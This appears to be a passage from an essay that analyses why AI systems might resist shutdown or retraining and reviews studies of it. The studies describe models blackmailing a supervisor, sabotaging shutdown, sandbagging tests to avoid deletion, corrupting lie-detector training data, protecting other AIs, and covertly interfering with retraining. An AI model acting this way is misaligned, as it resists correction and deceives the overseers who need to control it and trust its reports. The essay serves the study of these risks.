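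*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the AI early sets that goal back, whatever other goals the AI might have had. In the milk delivery example, this holds until the milk arrives. The paper concedes that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its size, so the argument cannot be used to predict what an AI will do.

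The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an AI may have several goals, and that staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We can't infer from the first goal that the AI will resist shutdown unless we know how it weighs them. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AIs would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a global catastrophe. A catastrophe would also set back most goals an AI might have, so this claim needs stronger assumptions than the claim that an AI would ordinarily be reluctant to stop work.

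Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show mathematically that goals that avoid shutdown are more common than goals that favour it. They assumed that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behaviour in training. In a new situation, each goal that favours shutdown then has a counterpart that favours some other state. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the goals favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that AIs do not learn this way. An AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because no albino snake appeared in training. His objection weakens the proof, but what an AI learns about shutdown still depends on its training and cannot be determined by counting possible goals.

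Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute even the claim about keeping goals. They argue that an agent does not act irrationally just by dropping a goal. If retraining tonight removed the forest AI's goal of having more forests, the AI would not be failing any goal it still had. They may be right about what rationality requires, but the AI still has an incentive to avoid the retraining, because this morning it has that goal and can predict that retraining would lead to fewer forests.

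### Designing an AI that does not mind

If an AI's loss from shutdown depends on its goals, developers might choose goals that would make shutdown no loss at all. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why this is difficult. An AI can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the forest AI leaves it alone, 10% if it interferes, and 90% if it tries to press the button. Its expected outcomes are 70, 94 and 46, so it interferes. Under Thornley's assumptions, any agent that prefers staying on will also interfere, and any agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it.

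One assumption is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad thinks an AI that respected people's wishes would care, at least once they had asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. A request could also give the forest AI evidence that it should stop. If the request convinced the AI that carrying on was more than 60% likely to leave no forest at all, the AI would do better to stop. But the request gives the AI this reason only if the harm people fear is also harm by the AI's own standards, which it would not be if they wanted the land for housing.

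Thornley's own proposal is an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time, but still tries to do as well as it can in whatever time it has. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, trained small agents to behave this way in a grid where they collected coins and could press a button to gain extra time. The agents learned to choose more or less at random whether to press the button, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible either way.

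Thorstad objects that such agents give up coins they could have had, and that they lose more when extra time would bring more coins. People often want an assistant that tries to have enough time to finish. The proposal also largely fails to address modification. An agent that is indifferent between two hours and five may still prefer five hours with its present goals to five hours with new ones.

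A more radical idea is to make shutdown the goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests telling an AI that its main aim is to be shut down, and promising to shut it down if it first does a reasonable job of another task. A weak AI would do the task, while one capable of escaping human control would use its abilities to switch itself off. Conitzer says the argument is far from watertight. One difficulty is that training could go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI that comes to value the steps towards a goal as much as the goal. An AI rewarded for each step towards its own shutdown may therefore avoid shutdown so that it can keep taking them.

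### How an AI's position differs from a ruler's

The forest AI does everything by comparing outcomes, without pain or fear. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drives" for this reason. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI that only compared outcomes would also lack the motive of revenge that Prince Johnson may have had against Samuel Doe. It would not panic, and scruples would not hold it back unless its goals included them.

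How much an AI loses in a shutdown depends on whether other copies keep running. If a thousand copies of the forest AI are planting trees, shutting one down makes almost no difference to the outcome, but retiring or retraining the whole model affects all of them at once. Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. Unlike most generals, a copy might therefore accept its own shutdown to protect the others.

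But copies may not be able to rely on one another. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines one copy of Claude working in Istanbul and another in Copenhagen. Neither is sure what the other is trying to do, so they start with limited trust and give each other more access as their confidence grows. The forest AI could expect to lose little by handing its work to a copy only if it was confident that the copy still wanted forests.

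A ruler committed to a cause can be in a similar position. A party leader who trusts his successor to carry on the revolution has less to lose than one whose enemies will undo his work. But he cannot store a copy of his convictions, and he has to guess whether his successor shares them.

Exile in Saudi Arabia spared Idi Amin prison and execution, so it removed most of F while leaving him without B. A self-preserving AI might welcome an equivalent, such as running forever on a small server without affecting anyone. The forest AI would gain nothing from this, because if it can no longer affect the forests, the outcome is still worth 40, however long it runs. Its developers could reduce its loss only by leaving it some power to act, handing the work to a successor with similar goals, or spending their own money on forests.

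### Legal rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose using law to lower the stakes. They model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other does, each player does better by attacking, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects to be turned off.

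The obvious remedy is to give the AI a right not to be shut down or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans could still make the AI work for them, with the AI getting 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI would obey, since attacking would bring it only 1,000. But this arrangement works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and the humans get more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to give both sides that much, and the right would achieve nothing.

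This right would help some AIs more than others. A self-preserving AI would gain a great deal. The forest AI would gain protection from retraining, worth up to 30, but if its owners gave it only other work, it would do little better than if they had shut it down.

Humans would also find such a promise hard to keep as AIs grew stronger. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. If the AI's chance of winning will later rise to 90%, the humans could expect only 8% from fighting then. Even if a peace deal at that point gave them the whole fifth that war would destroy, they would have 28%, less than the 40% they could expect by fighting at once. Here the humans have a motive like the one behind preventive killing, since they gain by striking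 before a possible rival becomes dangerous.

Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more profitable by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then, for example, invent a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. In the example of the growing AI, trade would have to enlarge the total by about 43% before 28% of it was worth as much as 40% is now.

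They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth β times the one before, all future trades together are worth at most 3/(1 − β), which exceeds 5,000 only when β is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, neither side can discount the future by more than about 20% a year, including any discount for the chance that trading ends. With a hundred trades a day, the condition is much easier to meet. The numbers are illustrative, but by the same reasoning, an AI that expects its owners to replace it soon may have little reason to prefer trade. The cooperative result also requires that neither side knows which trade will be the last, so announcing a retirement date could undermine it.

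Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even in the version with trade, because each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate. They accept that rights would not restrain an AI that had no use for human work and could defeat humanity with almost no losses. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) identifies another limit. If an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups of people, competition between them leaves each group with only what it would have had without a deal.

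Other proposals differ over how much control humans should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist. That would rule out forced retraining, the main way to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be dangerous. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights need not outlaw shutdown, because the law routinely balances conflicting human rights. A hearing before shutdown could make mistakes less likely, but it would not reduce what an AI loses if it is shut down.

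### Deals with AIs too weak to win

A deal does not need new laws if the AI has few alternatives. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs that cannot yet take over, in return for help making later, more dangerous AIs safe. According to a forum summary of the proposal, AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, whereas weaker ones might have no better option.

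Suppose the forest AI expects retraining, an outcome worth 10 to it. Its developers promise that if it reveals its real goal, they will shut it down without retraining it and spend money on forests, which is worth 50 to it. If the AI thinks they will keep their word with probability c, accepting is worth 10 + 40c. Resisting with a 5% chance of success is worth 14.5, so the AI should accept if c is above about 11%. With a 50% chance of success, resisting is worth 55, so the AI should refuse even if it trusts the offer completely.

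Developers could also try to build AIs that are easier to satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests making AIs prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Suppose an AI values resources by their square root and has a 4% chance of seizing all 100 units in the world. The gamble is worth 0.04 × √100 = 0.4 to it, the same as a certain payment of 0.16 units, since √0.16 = 0.4. An AI that valued every unit equally would need a certain payment of 4 units to match the gamble, 25 times as much. Promises of small payments are also easier to believe, because humans give up little by keeping them and can build up a record of doing so.

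Ambitious promises are harder to guarantee. In the discussion of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, one contributor worries that an AI company cannot know whether it will have any resources to give old models in the distant future. Breaking a promise could make later promises less believable. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats human credibility as only part of the problem, describing three types of barrier, none of which blocks every deal. It recommends working on all three.

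### Anthropic's promises to retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to old models, the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, and safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

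Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In its interview the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic gave it a newsletter, and staff review each essay before posting. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

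The arrangement resembles a comfortable exile. A self-preserving AI would have reason to value it, and if it regarded its weights as itself, storage alone would remove much of its loss. An outcome-driven AI would gain from its essays only to the extent that they changed the world, and from its saved weights only if someone later ran them and let it act. If the forest AI had a 10% chance of returning to work as effective as before, shutdown would be worth 46 instead of 40, and most of the loss would remain. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date.

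The promise also offers limited protection against modification. Anthropic can retrain a copy of a released model as long as it keeps the original weights, and the promise does not cover models retrained before release or wide use. Storing the forest AI's original weights would not stop a retrained copy from clearing forests.

In an interview, Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. This sounds more like an outcome-driven AI than a self-preserving one, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do to avoid retirement. Anthropic warns that an interview's context and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

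### Whether either side could believe the other

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes a situation in which halting an AI causes both sides a loss that a credible promise would prevent. This is the commitment problem again, but an AI is less able than a deposed general to judge whether a promise is sincere. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. A general can ask old friends what happened to the last man who accepted a pardon, but an AI may see only the records its developers show it and may be unable to tell a real offer from a test.

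Developers can also get out of a promise in a way that a ruler cannot. If they had promised the forest AI money for forests, they could retrain it until it no longer wanted the money, then ask it to release them from the promise. A believable deal with an outcome-driven AI would therefore have to protect its original goal as well as the system itself, perhaps by giving the money in advance to people the developers do not control.

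An AI might find it easier than a general to make its promises believable. Bostrom suggests that it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. Taraki and Amin could not have offered each other such proof. But verification requires a reliable way to read an AI's goals. Developers' methods for this are still imperfect, and an AI that could fake the evidence would have a strong incentive to do so.

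An honest AI can vouch only for itself, and its developers will eventually replace it. The mutualism paper models a changing population in which some AIs give up part of their resources to care for humans and misaligned variants give nothing. If caring takes 20% of an AI's resources, and a misaligned variant loses 40% on average to monitors when all the monitors are well aligned, caring is the better strategy. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer variants as misalignment spreads. Once more than half the population is misaligned, a variant loses less than 20% on average, and misaligned AIs take over. Humans who make a deal with one trustworthy AI therefore still have to monitor its successors, and cannot leave all the monitoring to AIs.

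## Experiments on AI models told they will be shut down or replaced

If a language model treated shutdown as a grave loss, it should do more to avoid permanent deletion than to avoid a pause, and even more if nobody else would finish its work. Since 2025, researchers have tested models in scenarios that vary these conditions. They can observe a model's behavior but mostly have to infer the reasons for it.

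### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Models read a fictional company's email and could infer from it that a supervisor planned to shut them down that afternoon and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The study found harmful conduct in models from Anthropic and other developers.

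The Anthropic team separately tested two possible causes of harmful behavior, the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. Some models faced replacement without any such conflict. Others faced no replacement, but their company's new direction conflicted with the goal in their instructions. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threat alone produced harmful actions and that the conflict alone led models to leak confidential documents.

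One would expect the leaks from an outcome-driven AI, which loses if its work goes wrong, no matter who does it. Harm under the threat alone looks more like self-preservation, though a model might also doubt that its successor would do the work as well. In one typical line of reasoning, quoted in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a model that had the goal of serving American interests chose blackmail because "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". That is a reason to protect B even without any F.

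In another, highly contrived scenario, a person's death would have prevented the replacement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) confirms that models took harmful actions there too. This experiment comes closest of all to a ruler's preventive killing. It shows that some 2025 models would act that way in a story built to allow it, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the blackmail exercise was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

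Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it took the events to be real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. The gap is hard to interpret because nobody assigned the model to either belief. It may have behaved better when it thought it was being tested, or it may have called the situation real mostly in runs where it was already treating the threat as serious.

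### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used a much plainer setting. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to accept it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

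A later version covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. When they were, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported a very different figure for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under nearly the same wording. The position of the instruction may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues note that it affects how often models sabotage shutdown.

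The comparison most relevant to F came from adding one sentence, "You will never run again", which Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* singled out as a trigger for disobedience. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as modest and limited to models that already resisted. A self-preserving AI would care about this sentence because it turns a pause into a permanent end. But a model that only wanted to finish the maths could care too, because it might get back to the problems after a pause but not after a permanent end.

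### Confused instructions and unfinished tasks

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction to follow, because the user had asked them both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of runs after a general warning that it must allow shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model did so in all 1,000 runs.

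When then told that it would be wiped and replaced, the model still complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. A separate replication on BlueDot Impact's blog used Palisade's own environment and found no resistance from o4-mini in 100 runs with the clearer instructions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no resistance in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance under those conditions was probably below 0.3%. This is strong evidence that these models would not disobey a clear order in this setting to save themselves, but it doesn't show that they lost nothing by being shut down. In the rule d(B + F) > k, a clear order raises k because it gives a model that cares about instructions more reason not to disobey. The model could still have had a preference for continuing that was too weak to outweigh the order.

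In another Palisade test, the shutdown request came after the models had submitted their answers, and they always complied. An AI that valued its existence for its own sake would have had as much to lose then as before, but a short-task AI would have had nothing left to lose. Palisade came to favour a related explanation, that training with rewards had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions.

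Persistence with a task is a small instance of the theory that most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown, not really an alternative to it, since the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop the work. But a goal that a user supplies ends with the task, and the user can override it in a sentence, whereas a goal that a model acquired in training might outlast the task and be harder to override.

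### Deletion compared with restriction

The 2025 models are now well behind the best available. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from the latest generation, in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, the model was an agent, able to act through software tools. A simulated person gave it a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept retraining, report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement.

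Agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition includes agents that protest and then comply. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, mostly by delaying, and in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person who had delegated it. That may be good judgement rather than resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, acted covertly in 55% of its cases.

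For 12 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues wrote a milder version in which the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion and kept its configuration and data. The share of runs in which self-preservation stopped the intended outcome fell from 24% to 12%, the largest effect of the eight changes they tried. Agents cited their own fate in 3% of runs, down from 10%, and still cited the task in 12%.

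In another version, the agent would still be deleted, but the work would get done without it. This halved the share of runs in which agents cited the task, to about 6%, and didn't change the share in which they cited their own fate. So what the agents said tracked two different losses, roughly the failed task that would matter to an outcome-driven AI and the deletion that would matter to a self-preserving one. This is better evidence than the result of Palisade's added sentence, which couldn't separate the two.

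Even so, the 12-point drop doesn't measure F. A restricted agent keeps some power to act as well as its existence, so B changes too. The milder version also changed several sentences of the scenario, any of which could have affected the rate. The effect differed greatly between models, with the rate falling by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but barely changing for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who or what would bear the cost.

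| What the agent did | Condition | Rate | Comparison | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a knowledge test on purpose | A high score would get it replaced and deleted | 24% | The score changed nothing | 5% |
| Mislabelled data for training a lie detector | The detector would monitor the agent | 21% | It would monitor another agent or an employee | 7% |
| Resisted deleting its own memory | The memory held a clinic's only notes | 54% | It held no such notes | 10% |
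| Protected a service from a cost cut | The service was an ordinary tool | 64% | The service was the agent | 51% |

The knowledge test gives the clearest evidence that agents act differently when they are threatened. Nobody had asked the agent to shut down, so it was acting to prevent a decision that people had not yet made. But agents resisted most often when a clinic would lose its notes or a tool would be cut. The difference in the cost-cut scenario could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that agents protected themselves more than they protected the tool.

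Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found no effect of a threat to an AI agent's existence on how often it broke the rules. They gave ten models ordinary computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate was half a percentage point lower with an existential threat than without one. Blocking the official route raised the number of runs with violations from 4 out of 210 to 37 out of 210.

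One possible reason for the disagreement is that the shortcuts mainly helped to finish the job. A threat gives an agent reason to break a rule only if breaking it makes the threat less likely to come true (d in the rule). In the knowledge test, by contrast, a wrong answer directly reduced the chance of deletion. Violations were also so rare in *Instrumental Choices* that a small effect of the threat would have been easy to miss.

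### Replacement by a relative or a rival

An outcome-driven AI should have less reason to resist replacement if its successor shares its goals. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by asking 23 models to judge 1,000 proposed software upgrades twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The two systems had the same scores both times, and the replacement's were always slightly better on average.

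A model counted as biased if it rejected the upgrade when playing the old system but recommended it when playing the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did so in more than 40% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%, and one version of Grok 4 in 77.7%. When playing the old system, the models typically cited switching costs that they dismissed when playing the new one.

Migliarini and colleagues then gave two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B different descriptions of the successor. Calling it a fine-tuned version of the old system cut the bias by 9 points in one model and 16 in the other, while mentioning a competitor raised it by about 5 points. When models judged real products by name, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%.

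This resembles a ruler's willingness to hand over power to his son but not to a general from another faction. A simpler explanation is that a model told to speak for the old system argues its side, as a lawyer would. In a control with no assigned side, the models' judgements were closer to those they gave as the new system, so most of the distortion came from defending the old one. Both reluctance to be replaced and arguing an assigned side could explain that result. Low bias does not always mean good judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores.

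Models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had worked well with. Their prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. In a separate Google DeepMind study, models almost entirely stopped using sabotage to preserve themselves when the prompts lacked such language. Persistence with a task therefore explains the Berkeley result poorly. Self-preservation also explains it poorly, since the model that intervened was not the one facing shutdown.

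Something similar happened when Lynch and colleagues placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to modify a model by removing its internal representations related to introspection, over the agent's earlier objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it from the team in 11. Eleven other models all sometimes intervened openly, but only one of them, Kimi K2.6, hid an intervention, in one of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its rate is probably higher than it would be in a typical dispute over retraining.

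### Requests to stop during ordinary work

Most shutdowns are much more routine than these scenarios. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of software work, some of it from real developers' conversations. They made 63,000 requests to seven models, which could check a signature to see whether a request was genuine.

Models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. These rates cannot be compared with the 26.4% in *SurvAIval*, where agents learned that they would lose something and then had to decide for themselves what to do.

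Models' stated reasons for carrying on included doubts about who had sent the request, the importance of the task and the wish to finish work that was nearly done. They were least likely to carry on when told that the task itself had been cancelled. This would be expected if most continued for the sake of the task, although many gave no reason.

When Fable 5 had no way to check signatures on shutdown requests, its failure rate on the harder set rose from 0% to 23%. But it also ignored 31 of 32 false shutdown requests planted in files, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32. A model that refuses to stop for an unverified message may be guarding against an impostor, but a test without signatures would record this as resistance.

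### Role-play and suspicion of a test

A model may also resist because it is continuing a familiar plot. Science fiction is full of computers that fight their own shutdown, and a model trained on it might imitate them without having any stake in the outcome. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence for this in a related test of research sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude. The model stood to lose the same thing in both cases, but under another name it seems to have drawn less on its training in how Claude should behave.

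The models' suspicion that they were being tested can't explain all their resistance. In *SurvAIval*, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test in at least 95% of the runs examined, yet showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference about as often when it said it suspected a test (7 of 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 of 8), though these samples are very small.

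These results count against the idea that models resist only when they believe the threat is real. They don't rule out role-play, because a model that knows it is in a test can still play the part it thinks the test calls for. The developers' conversations in *ShutdownMod* are more useful here because other AI models judged them no easier to recognise as tests than records of real use. In these conversations, most of the tested models stopped nearly every time.

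### Training that removed the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied why Claude 4 models had behaved so badly in the fictional dilemmas and how to prevent it. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when a model was given tools and placed in a dramatic story, it fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from text earlier in its training.

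Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced misconduct across three tests, including the blackmail test, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma instead of facing one itself, worked as well as the largest set of direct examples.

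Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour on a broader audit. Training directly on the dilemmas did not, so it may have taught the model little more than how to pass the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original tests.

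The training seems to have changed what the models were willing to do more than what they stood to lose. One retrained model still noted that its replacement conflicted with its goals, but wrote that this "doesn't give me license to resist it through unethical means". In terms of the simple rule, k had risen, but B + F had not obviously fallen. Claude Haiku 5.5's results in *SurvAIval* fit this reading, since it often stalled when facing deletion but rarely deceived anyone or interfered.

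Developers can also train the opposite tendency. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained on short examples treating continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. One model argued for its own continued operation strongly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though it neither refused nor deceived. Two equally capable models could therefore differ greatly in how much they resist shutdown.

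### What the tests can show about more capable systems

The experiments can show whether a particular change, such as threatening deletion instead of restriction, affects what a given model does. They show much less about how a more capable model would behave, even one with exactly the same goals. The forest AI did better to accept shutdown when a precaution meant giving up 4 to gain only 3, because it cut the chance of shutdown by just 0.05. If greater ability let the AI cut that chance by 0.5 with the same precaution, it would gain 30 and do better to resist. A developer who saw it comply in every test would have learned nothing about how much it would lose by being shut down.

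A more capable system would have more ways to avoid a shutdown before anyone asked for one. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model which manipulated its operator into never sending a shutdown request would pass their test perfectly. This matters for the comparison with purges because a ruler who kills preventively acts before his rival does. Of the tests described here, the knowledge test in *SurvAIval* comes closest to testing for such early action, but it offered the agent one obvious way to protect itself and lasted only a few turns.

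Nearly all of the models' goals in these experiments came from their instructions. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals or have told to choose their own. Such tests could show whether a lasting goal produces more resistance than an assigned one, but not whether ordinary training produces lasting goals.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence that AI systems try to preserve themselves as "weakly plausible". This meant that the evidence pointed towards self-preservation but had serious flaws, not that the danger was unlikely. The paper reviewed 19 studies of this and related dangers, all on models from mid-2025 or earlier, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The newer tests vary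 the stakes more carefully, but they still rely on simulated people and short tasks.

Some of this uncertainty will be hard to remove. The most informative test would give a highly capable system a real chance to prevent its own shutdown, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly run such realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. Developers can safely test weaker models this way, but those models may comply only because they would be unlikely to succeed if they resisted.
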